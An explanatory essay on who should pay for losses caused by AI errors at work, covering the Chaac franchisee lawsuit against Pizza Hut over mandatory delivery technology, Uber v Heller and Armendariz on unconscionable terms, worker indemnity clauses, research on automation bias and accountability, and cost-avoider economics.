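Even if Chaac proves what caused its losses, it must also prove how much it lost. A loss of $100 million is about $900,000 per restaurant. Chaac claims both lost profits and the lost value of the business, which can overlap because the price of a business depends largely on its expected profits. Texas courts require proof of lost profits with reasonable certainty, so showing a drop in sales is not enough.

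### The case so far

Pizza Hut told Restaurant Business (*Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech*) that it was reviewing the claim and would respond through "the appropriate legal channels". On 8 June it filed a broad denial, according to Food On Demand. In Texas, a general denial requires the claimant to prove its case, but the defendant doesn't have to give its own version of events. Pizza Hut may therefore not explain the slower deliveries for some time.

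The case is before Judge Andrea Bouressa (Casady, 2026, *Litigation Roundup*). The Texas Business Court had published no written opinion in the case by 19 November 2026. In a September ruling in a different case, Bouressa held that at the pleading stage a court cannot weigh what caused direct losses but can reject claims for indirect losses that are too remote. Chaac describes its lost profits and enterprise value as consequential, or indirect, losses, so Pizza Hut could try to have the largest part of the claim dismissed before trial.

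After the lawsuit began, Yum sold Pizza Hut's business outside mainland China to LongRange Capital for about $1.5 billion, according to a September report by Latham & Watkins (2026), which represented the lenders. A change of owner does not by itself release a company from claims under its existing contracts. Yum will continue to provide Byte, its restaurant technology platform, according to Chain Store Age (2026). A franchisee that wants a change to that software may now have to persuade Pizza Hut to ask Yum for it.

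### What a restaurant manager could argue

If Chaac disciplined a restaurant manager for slow deliveries, the manager could argue, as Chaac does against Pizza Hut, that a company that requires a tool and controls its settings has a weak case for blaming the user for the tool's errors. The manager could not switch off Dragontail, hide upcoming orders from drivers or choose another delivery company. But the argument would not excuse problems he could control, such as scheduling too few cooks on a Friday night.

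Chaac is a large company that signed a commercial contract, and it could take legal advice, negotiate terms or decline the deal. Courts have less reason to protect such a company from a bad deal than to protect a worker, like Chaac's manager, who had to accept the employer's terms. This difference also matters in *Uber v Heller*. The manager can make a stronger case that his terms are unfair, but he has far less money to bring it.

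Chaac is claiming lost profits, so it has to prove that Dragontail caused the losses and how large they were. If Chaac tried to make the manager pay for late deliveries, it would normally have to prove that his carelessness caused them. Missing order logs would weaken both claims. Unlike a franchisee, the manager does not bear the restaurant's ordinary trading losses, but he could still lose his job over slow deliveries.

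A victory for Chaac would therefore do little for him directly, because it would probably depend on Pizza Hut's promise to use "reasonable business judgment". Few restaurant managers have an employment contract in which the employer promises to choose software reasonably.

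## Uber v Heller: when a court refuses a one-sided term

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned about $400 to $600 a week for 40 to 50 hours of work. In 2017 he started a class action, arguing that he was legally an employee and that Uber had broken Ontario's employment law. Uber replied that his contract required every dispute to be settled in Amsterdam through arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Starting arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, most of a year's earnings.

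In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce this term because it was unconscionable. A worker whose contract requires them to repay losses from AI errors could try the same argument, particularly where no statute bars the claim for repayment.

### Fourteen pages and two clicks

The first time drivers logged on, the app showed them a standard contract of around 14 pages, and they had to click "I agree" twice. The contract applied Dutch law and required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration, both under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation. It did not include the cost of either. The fees came to $14,500, and a lawyer would have been extra. A driver claiming $2,000 in unpaid wages would have had to pay more than seven times that sum to begin.

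An Ontario judge put Heller's lawsuit on hold in favour of arbitration, and the province's Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In June 2020 the Supreme Court sided with Heller, eight to one. Seven of those eight judges relied on unconscionability.

Arbitrators normally decide for themselves whether they have the power to hear a case. Under that rule, Heller would have had to pay the fee before he could argue that it was unfair, so the majority decided the issue itself. It did not decide whether he was an employee.

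### Unequal power and a bad bargain

Justices Abella and Rowe, writing for the seven, required an inequality of bargaining power and an "improvident" bargain that resulted from it.

Bargaining power is unequal when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests when making a contract. Sometimes that party is desperate, like a ship's captain stranded at sea who will pay any price for rescue, and sometimes only the other side can really understand the terms. Heller could not negotiate the terms, and he knew far less than a multinational company about international arbitration. Even if he had read all 14 pages, he would not have learned about the fee, because Uber had not attached the Chamber's rules.

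An improvident bargain is one that gives the stronger party too much or costs the weaker party too much. Judges assess this as things stood when the parties made the contract, so a fair term does not become unconscionable because things later turn out badly. Uber's clause failed because the fees were out of proportion to any award a driver could reasonably have expected. Since arbitration was the only way to enforce the contract, a driver who could not afford the fees could not enforce any rights under it.

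The two parts of the test are connected. A very unfair bargain can suggest that one party could not protect its interests, since people with equal power seldom agree to such terms.

Uber had asked for a stricter test, under which Heller would have had to show that the deal was grossly unfair, that he lacked suitable advice, that something like illiteracy or illness had caused an overwhelming imbalance in bargaining power, and that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him. The majority rejected these as fixed requirements. Knowledge would be especially hard to prove for AI terms, because an employer that gives the same template to thousands of staff may never have thought about any one of them.

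The majority also said that a standard contract does not by itself prove unequal bargaining power. Such contracts are often useful, and a company can reduce the problem by explaining a harsh term clearly. An employer that put a repayment clause on a separate page and explained it to each new employee would be in a better position than Uber.

### Two judges who disagreed with the test

Justice Brown agreed that the term was invalid, but on grounds of public policy. In his view, a contract cannot keep someone from having a dispute decided according to law, either openly or by making the process unaffordable. He concluded that drivers were entitled to "the rule of law, not the rule of Uber". At the hearing, Uber's lawyer would not concede that even a clause demanding $10 billion upfront would necessarily prevent a driver from having a dispute decided.

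Justice Brown thought the majority had made unconscionability far too loose. Almost every contract involves some difference in power, so he would have required a particular vulnerability as well. Otherwise, he feared, judges would decide cases by intuition. His public policy argument would not help a worker who has to repay AI losses, because a repayment clause leaves the worker free to go to court.

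Justice Côté, the only dissenter, would have held Heller to the agreement but made Uber advance the filing fees. She pointed out that the fees would make a small claim as uneconomic for Uber as for a driver, and that the hearing could take place outside Amsterdam, which was the legal seat of the arbitration. A comparison with small claims seemed artificial to her because the proposed class action was for C$400 million. She would also have required proof that Uber knew of the driver's vulnerability, and Uber could not have known his income or education when he signed up.

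Côté's solution would have removed the fee for Heller and left more of the contract in place. But other drivers would still have found the fee in the same contract and probably given up. The point about small claims is also weak in practice, because Uber handled the payments between customers and drivers and so had much less need to start a claim to get its money.

### The American sliding scale

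American courts usually look for unfairness both in how the parties agreed to a term and in what it says. In California, the leading decision is the state Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000).

Marybeth Armendariz and Dolores Olague-Rodgers were supervisors earning $38,000 a year. As a condition of employment, they had agreed to arbitrate any claim of wrongful dismissal, and they could recover only the wages lost up to the date of the award. The employer had accepted no such limits on its own claims. If it dismissed someone for stealing trade secrets, the employee had to arbitrate the dismissal, while the employer could sue over the theft in court.

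Procedural unfairness is unfairness in how a contract was made. It can be oppression, where the weaker party has no real chance to negotiate, or surprise, where a harsh term is hidden or unexpected. Substantive unfairness means the term itself is overly harsh or one-sided. A worker must show some of both, but the California Supreme Court applied a sliding scale, so the harsher the term, the less evidence of procedural unfairness the worker needs, and vice versa.

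The supervisors' agreement failed on both counts. They could not negotiate it, and the judges observed that few people can refuse a job over an arbitration clause. An employer may give itself better terms than its staff if it has a legitimate business reason, but wanting an advantage in disputes is not one. The court required at least a "modicum of bilaterality", so the employer had to accept some of the same restrictions.

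Under section 208 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as quoted in the textbook chapter *Unconscionable Contracts* (2016), if a term is unconscionable, a court may refuse to enforce any of the contract, enforce the rest without the term, or limit how the term applies. As in the Canadian test, the term must have been unconscionable when the parties made the contract. Section 208 does not specify how unfair a term must be to count as unconscionable.

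The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, has a similar rule for sales of goods. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council prints with its own version, the rule lets judges reject unfair terms openly instead of straining to misread them. Its purpose, the comment adds, is to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, and courts should not disturb an allocation of risks merely because one party had more power. An employer would rely heavily on that last point, since a repayment clause allocates risk.

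*Sliding Scales of Justice*, a note in the *California Law Review*, reports that California courts decide many more unconscionability cases than other states' courts and use the sliding scale far more often. A worker in Ohio or Texas therefore cannot count on the same treatment.

### A clause that makes the worker pay

Both cases concerned arbitration clauses, which decide where and how people can enforce their rights, whereas a repayment clause creates a debt. Judges would have to extend the reasoning to repayment clauses, and the "modicum of bilaterality" would not apply neatly, since an employer does not normally ask its staff to reimburse it for the employer's own errors. The American worker's position is easier in one respect, because federal law protects arbitration agreements, but not repayment clauses, from state rules that single them out.

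An employer might write:

> The worker will repay the company, on demand, for all loss caused by any AI output the worker has approved, whether or not the worker could have found the error.

Suppose three people sign this clause, and each later approves an output that costs the company $90,000.

| | Employee | Freelance editor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Approves pension payments calculated by AI | Checks an AI translation of a machine manual | Approves insurance prices proposed by AI |
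| Pay | $45,000 a year | $900 for the job | $400,000 a year |
| Means of checking | Name and amount only, no logs | The original text and a week | Full logs and the power to reject a price |
| How they agreed | Had to sign to get the job | Could have turned the job down | Negotiated the clause with a lawyer's help |
| Canadian test | Probably refused | Uncertain | Probably enforced |
| Californian test | Probably refused | Uncertain | Probably enforced |

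The employee has the best case, although the employer can say that the clause was explicit and that, unlike Heller, she knew exactly what she was promising. Without logs or error rates, she could not estimate how often she would have to pay or how much. This matters because the Canadian majority asked whether a person in Heller's position could appreciate the term's financial implications. The employee also received nothing extra for accepting unlimited liability.

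The employer would struggle to find a business reason for the clause. Making her pay might encourage her to check the name and the amount, but it cannot help her find an error in data she cannot open. In California she may not need the doctrine, because state statutes limit such claims. Her case would be weaker under Brown's stricter approach, because an ordinary applicant with other job offers may have no particular vulnerability.

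Her case would be much weaker if the employer gave her the logs and enough time, limited the clause to careless mistakes and capped repayment at, say, $500. She still could not have negotiated, but the bargain would no longer be very harsh, and both tests require an unfair term as well as an unfair process.

The editor's freedom to refuse the job is of limited help to the company, because Heller was also free to refuse his contract and could not negotiate it. But an editor with a dozen clients depends far less on any one of them. She also has the original text, so she can find most mistranslations and estimate the risk before setting her fee.

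But she is taking on unlimited liability in return for a $900 fee, and the loss is a hundred times that. The clause also covers faults that even a good editor would miss. The company's argument would be stronger if she could buy insurance at a reasonable price. If one publisher supplied most of her income and presented the clause after she had started work, her case would look much more like the employee's.

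For the specialist, the negotiation matters more than the salary. *Armendariz* approved an earlier decision, *Stirlen v Supercuts*, in which a chief financial officer's contract still counted as a take-it-or-leave-it form because he had no chance to negotiate it. The specialist did negotiate. Suppose she got access to the logs and an extra $50,000 a year in return for the clause. In Canada she would probably fail to show unequal bargaining power, and a court would not refuse the clause for harshness alone. In California she would have almost no procedural unfairness for a court to weigh alongside the harsh term.

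The answer could change if she had bargained only over her salary and the employer had refused to discuss the clause. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted the American jurist Karl Llewellyn, who argued that when people sign a form, they specifically agree only to the few terms they bargained over and accept the rest on the assumption that it contains nothing unreasonable.

### Indemnities that workers have signed

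Few reported decisions concern clauses that make workers reimburse an employer, and none appears to involve AI output. The employers won in two cases from the securities business.

Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong Court Rules In Favour Of Employer On Indemnity Provision* (2023) describes the closest example, *Black Marble Securities v Lee Yan Chi*. A broker had promised to bear her employer's loss if her clients failed to pay for their trades. Two clients defaulted within a year of her joining. She argued that the promise broke the law on wage deductions and that it was a penalty, which courts do not enforce. The judge rejected both arguments and ordered her to repay about HK$3 million (roughly US$380,000), less what the firm had already withheld from her pay. Mayer Brown does not mention any argument about unconscionability.

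Legal Wires reports that Singapore's High Court ordered a dealer to pay a stockbroking firm more than S$1.2 million. The dealer had to indemnify the firm for losses on her clients' trades. The court did not accept all of the firm's arguments, and the dealer appealed.

These decisions show that a court may hold a worker to a promise to pay a very large sum, but they are an imperfect guide to AI clauses. The Hong Kong broker earned commission, and the losses came from her own clients, whom she could assess to some extent. The employee approving pension payments, by contrast, did not choose the AI system and gains nothing from the extra payments it handles.

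Canadian law supports arguments on both sides. Doorey (2012), in *The Right to Indemnity in Employment Contracts*, explains that Canadian courts generally do not make employees reimburse employers for ordinary carelessness, because employees lack the money and the bargaining power. The exceptions include gross negligence and some highly skilled, highly paid staff. But in *Douglas v Kinger*, the Ontario Court of Appeal said that a worried employer "can contract for the employee's liability". An employer would quote that line to defend the clause. The employee could answer that the same passage says the employer can dictate the terms, which is the first half of the test in *Heller*.

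Doorey also discusses *Gichuru v Smith*, in which a trainee lawyer in British Columbia sued his supervisor for wrongful dismissal. Each had promised to indemnify the other for losses caused by a breach of their agreement, and the supervisor tried to use this to defeat the claim. The court rejected the argument because a party cannot use an indemnity to avoid paying for its own wrong. An employee could make a related argument if the employer had bought an AI system it knew was unreliable.

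Almost all American courts also reject terms that free an employer from liability for its own negligence towards employees, according to the Minnesota Court of Appeals in *Bunia v. Knight Ridder*. A repayment clause is different because it makes the employee pay for harm to the company or its customers. But it has much the same effect if it covers losses caused by the employer's carelessness in choosing the AI system.

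Cases may be scarce partly because employers rarely use such clauses for ordinary staff. In ACC's *Employee Indemnification*, a discussion among in-house lawyers, one wrote that they included indemnities for independent contractors "but never employees". Another said they would not sign an employment contract that contained one. A few lawyers' comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that freelancers are more likely than employees to have such a clause in their contracts.

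### Why the doctrine protects few workers in practice

Courts rarely use unconscionability. Even the majority in *Heller* said that freedom of contract remains the general rule, and Brown thought the doctrine's use should be "highly exceptional". In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, Fortnow and Kim go further for AI, arguing that until there are specific regulations for AI products, courts should not enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms that change the ordinary rules on liability. They are writing about suppliers' terms for consumers. Applied to employment, their proposal would defeat the employee's clause without proof that it was extreme, but it would also defeat a modest clause with a $500 cap.

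The doctrine also works slowly, and only after a dispute has begun. Heller signed his first Uber contract in 2016 and sued in 2017. By 2020 he had won only the right to have an Ontario court hear his case, and no judge had decided whether he was an employee. He at least had a class action, which spreads legal costs over many people.

An employee who receives a demand for $3,000 will usually find it cheaper to pay than to hire a lawyer. If the employer sues, she can raise unconscionability as a defence. But many employers can put pressure on her without suing, for example by holding back a bonus or offering to forgive the debt if she resigns. An employer can therefore collect money under a clause that no court would enforce, as long as the employee believes it binds her.

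Even when a worker wins, the court may remove only part of what the employer wrote. In Heller's case, the court struck out the arbitration clause and left the rest of his contract alone. A judge using section 208 could limit the repayment clause to errors the employee could have found. The employee would then owe nothing for a fault in the hidden data, but could still owe the whole $90,000 for paying the wrong person when the name was on her screen.

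If the worst a court will do is trim an unfair clause, an employer risks little by starting with the harshest version. *Armendariz* offers some protection against this. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce any of the arbitration agreement, partly because its several unfair terms suggested a systematic effort to give employees a worse way to bring claims. It also held that judges could not save the agreement by adding terms to make it fair.

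An employer can avoid the doctrine by leaving repayment out of the contract and relying on discipline instead. If it dismisses the employee under the staff handbook after the $90,000 error, it is not asking a court to enforce a promise, so a judge has no term to refuse. She could challenge only the dismissal, and most American states give her little protection against that.

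## Experiments: does being answerable make people check better?

An employer's best justification for making staff answer for AI errors, whether through a repayment clause or the threat of dismissal, is that people who answer for errors take more care to prevent them. A clerk who expects to explain a bad quote to her manager has a reason to check the price list, but if she knows nobody will ask, she can save two minutes by trusting the software. Negligence law relies partly on the same reasoning. If it holds for AI, patients and customers would suffer from more errors if workers no longer had to answer for them.

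### Students in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists began testing this argument in the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a baseline experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

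The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

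In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. They again gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, and the researchers varied which part. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not. Accountability for narrower goals, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit. An employer that checks only whether a clerk handles thirty quotes an hour is holding her accountable for speed.

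This is early evidence, from students who had little at stake. Checking was also about as easy as it could be, because a gauge that was always right was on the same screen as the aid's message. The experiment supports the claim that accountable people look more carefully, but it cannot show what they would find if nothing on the screen revealed the error.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested accountability with professional pilots who flew computerised cockpits, and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation performed better. Professionals may already feel answerable, so a researcher's instruction may add little. Or the more conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case the feeling did not cause the checking.

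Later experiments were small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, could find no published research on accountability and automation that had tested anyone other than these students and those in the 2000 experiment. Wilkins had 40 people play a game with an automated partner, and half of the people expected an interview afterwards. Expecting an interview changed how many resources they shared and the two players' individual scores, but made no significant difference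 to the combined score.

### Explaining a decision and paying for it

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for an error. Wilkins defines accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions, and responsibility as an obligation fixed in advance. A clause that makes a worker repay every loss creates such an obligation, but she may never have to explain how she checked for errors.

The difference probably affects how people think. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability between people, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person cares about how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. A repayment clause, by contrast, applies only when something has gone wrong, however well the worker checked.

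Employees also usually know what their manager wants, which is often speed. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla acknowledge in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people often try harder and decide better when they are more accountable. But people can make worse decisions when they guess what the person judging their work wants to see.

### Doctors told that they were fully responsible

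The closest test with a recent AI model comes from Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online platform and gave them ten written cases, half of them difficult. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise the original one.

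Liu and Wu randomly assigned the doctors to four groups. One group read that doctors bore full responsibility for the result, and another read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received cues about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed, which the researchers call dynamic responsibility. The control group had no such arrangement. The main analysis covered 96 doctors, 24 in each group.

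Doctors with full responsibility got 59.6% of their final diagnoses right, about the same as the control group's 59.2%. The group that shared responsibility equally got 49.6%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The group with cues at moments of disagreement got 71.7%, a clear improvement of about one more correct diagnosis per doctor across ten cases.

The experiment is too small to prove that full responsibility does nothing. Its margin of error allows for anything from nine percentage points worse to ten points better. The doctors also faced no real lawsuit and answered to no real employer. Because a case ended as soon as the doctor and the AI agreed, the experiment could not test whether responsibility helps doctors find an error they share with the AI.

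Still, many workplace sign-offs resemble the arrangement that made no measurable difference, because a worker reads only once, before starting work, that she is responsible for whatever the AI produces. The more useful cue came when there was something specific to reconsider. Liu and Wu warn that such cues could lose their effect as people tire of them.

An ongoing trial should help explain which part of accountability matters. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand, most of them with an AI tool. Some participants will be answerable for the tool's errors, while others will use a tool whose errors are the responsibility of a separate team of analysts. A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will separately test the effects of who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance,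 and whether users can challenge the AI. The trial runs until December 2027 and has no published results yet.

### When care is not enough

People with no stake in a task seem to rely on AI more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies without the bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the three of the nine with similar conditions found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice. That supports making workers answerable, but experts also know more than crowd workers, so the difference may come from knowledge as well as motive.

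Expertise does not prevent the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with fake AI suggestions. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A tool on sale should be wrong far less often than these fake suggestions were, but it can be harder to stay alert for rare errors.

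The older crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, gives a fairer picture of what a good tool does. Forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, yet automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes that remained. A hospital would rightly want its clinicians to use that system, but if it blamed them for every remaining mistake, it would be blaming them for many that the AI had contributed to, nearly half of the total.

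Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

Small changes to a tool can affect how well people check its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix a wrong AI suggestion if fixing it took extra effort. Making corrections easier would probably be cheaper for an employer than threatening the reviewers.

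In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI results and then with results that the researchers had invented. The analysis covered five radiologists. In four cases of lung cancer, the fake AI result wrongly labelled the X-ray normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and 33% with it. They missed 20.7% when the fake AI results also included boxes around supposedly suspicious areas on other X-rays. The boxes may have left the radiologists more attention for the images without one.

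Other features that seem helpful can backfire. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of checking data that an AI system has extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people judge the answers quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words or word fragments as uncertain made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relationships in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

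Workers rarely choose these features. Suppliers design them and employers select or configure them, so an employer can make its staff worse at checking while telling them they are fully responsible.

### Policies that assume people can supervise

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents on rules that depend on such checking: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two disputed risk assessment tools in the United States. Some policies restricted decisions made without any human involvement, while stricter ones required the human's review to be "meaningful".

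Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies do further damage by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the official who was supposed to supervise it when it fails. Green would require agencies to show that any proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review.

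Green's conclusion is too broad for some workplace tools. The sales clerk can look up a price, but many of the algorithms he considers predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk, and a judge or social worker cannot look up the right answer. His demand for evidence would still be just as useful in the clerk's office. The wholesaler could slip ten wrong quotes into a week's work and count how many she catches at her normal pace. If she catches two, ordering her to be more careful is unlikely to fix the problem.

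The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that making people aware of it is enough.

AI agents are harder to supervise than tools that give one answer at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review, so their users are as short of time as the senior engineer with 3,000 lines of code to read. Some experienced developers cope by assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

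Mitchell and colleagues also warn that supervision becomes harder the longer people rely on agents, because they lose practice in the work they are meant to judge. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it does not measure how many errors supervisors miss. It recommends, mostly to developers and employers, pauses at important decisions, rotation of supervisors, and training that keeps supervisors' skills in use. Telling users that they are responsible would not provide any of these measures.

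### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Workers also respond to what they expect to happen if something goes wrong. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who also led the X-ray study, describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told the jurors about AI.

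| What the jurors heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and some of its negative results are known to be wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect", which would explain why jurors became more lenient once they learned how often it fails. For the third row, the researchers told jurors what share of negative results were wrong. A doctor may find it hard to produce such figures in court if the supplier of their AI scribe forbids users to publish test results.

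A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, involved 282 people. It used the same hypothetical case as the researchers' earlier work, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. Only 53% did when the radiologist looked twice, before and after seeing the result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the second look reduced the doctor's liability risk without helping the patient. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second look would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

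Reading every scan twice may still be good practice, because a radiologist who forms an opinion first is less likely to adopt the AI's. But an employer that only wants protection from lawsuits could require a second look that lasts a few seconds.

Judgments about treatment follow a similar pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,808 people, who were either members of the public in the United States and Germany or German physicians. All read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

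When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings. The American results match those of Tobia and colleagues in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, who surveyed the public in March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot.

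These results do not establish how real juries decide, because the participants read short descriptions, heard no opposing lawyers and did not deliberate. The average rating for every version of the chemotherapy case was also above the middle of the scale, so participants usually considered even a doctor who rejected standard advice fairly reasonable.

Observers can also hold a person less responsible when they think the AI had more control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision made with varying amounts of AI involvement. They rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI did little and 3.87 when it did a lot. But the scenarios told participants how much authority the human had. A real jury that sees only a signature may assume the signer had full control.

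### Following the machine, or refusing to

These results give a radiologist a reason to agree with an AI system that reports an abnormality, even if she thinks it is wrong. Suppose she is 95% sure that a suspicious patch on an X-ray is harmless. If she orders another scan, the patient loses time and money and may worry, but the radiologist is unlikely to be sued. If she overrules the AI and the patch turns out to be cancer, the record will show that she dismissed a correct finding.

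Bernstein and colleagues found a hint of this in the X-ray pilot. In eight cases without cancer, the fake AI wrongly reported an abnormality. Radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 80.5% of readings when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result, and in 86% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. Without AI, the figure was 51.4%. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI may feel safer when its opinion is on record. The pilot had only five radiologists and no real risk of a lawsuit, so the finding needs a larger test.

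Blame can also push a worker to reject good advice. If the wholesaler punishes its clerk for approving a wrong quote but never for redoing a correct one, she is safest working out every quote by hand. At ten minutes each, she would spend nearly 17 hours on 100 quotes to avoid a single error, and the wholesaler would be paying for that work as well as for the AI system meant to replace it.

Liu and Wu's results do not clearly show this kind of defensive rejection. Doctors with full responsibility revised their diagnoses less often than those who received cues at moments of disagreement, but so did the control group. Whether a worker leans toward accepting or rejecting the AI's advice probably depends on which mistake the employer or a court would notice. In both cases, she puts protecting herself ahead of the quality of the decision.

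### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers have a rule that a loss like this should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi argued for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party then has a reason to spend money on prevention only when it is worthwhile. Morgan Lewis's advice to companies about dividing AI risks follows similar reasoning.

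Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes with AI. Twenty contain errors that cost $5,000 each, or $100,000 in total. Carefully reviewing all the notes costs $8,000 in working time. The supplier could instead repair the software for $30,000, which would halve the errors.

If the errors are visible and review catches 60% of them, it prevents 12 and saves $60,000. If they are nearly invisible, like a remark missing from both the note and the transcript, review might catch only 5%. It would then prevent one error and save $5,000, which is less than the review costs. The supplier's repair prevents ten errors in either case and saves $50,000. The table shows the cost of prevention plus the cost of the remaining errors.

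| What the parties do | Review catches 60% | Review catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Careful review only | $48,000 | $103,000 |
| Repair only | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $58,000 | $85,500 |

When review catches 60% of the errors, the person reading the notes is the cheapest avoider, and there is a sound economic argument for making her answerable, but at 5% the cheapest avoider is the supplier. Making the reader pay would then transfer the loss to her without preventing much of it, and might lead her to spend $8,000 worth of time on a review that saves $5,000. Review beats repair in this example only if it catches more than 28% of the errors, so an employer that has never measured its catch rate does not know who should bear the loss.

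The supplier's position improves further if it has many customers, because a repair helps all of them while a worker's review helps only her own clinic. If ten identical clinics use the software, one $30,000 repair costs $3,000 per clinic. With visible errors, each clinic would then do best with both measures, which would cut its total cost from $48,000 to $31,000.

The rule also works only if the party who bears the loss can pay for it. Suppose the clinic makes the worker liable for every error and expects her to do the $8,000 review in her own time. The errors are visible, and she has $30,000 in savings. She loses all of it whether or not she does the review, because she owes $100,000 if she skips it and still owes $40,000 for the eight errors she misses if she does it. The review would be worth its cost to her only if she had more than $48,000.

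Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 article on people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Real workers may check carefully even with no savings, because they also care about their patients, their reputation and their job, but they have those motives with or without a repayment clause.

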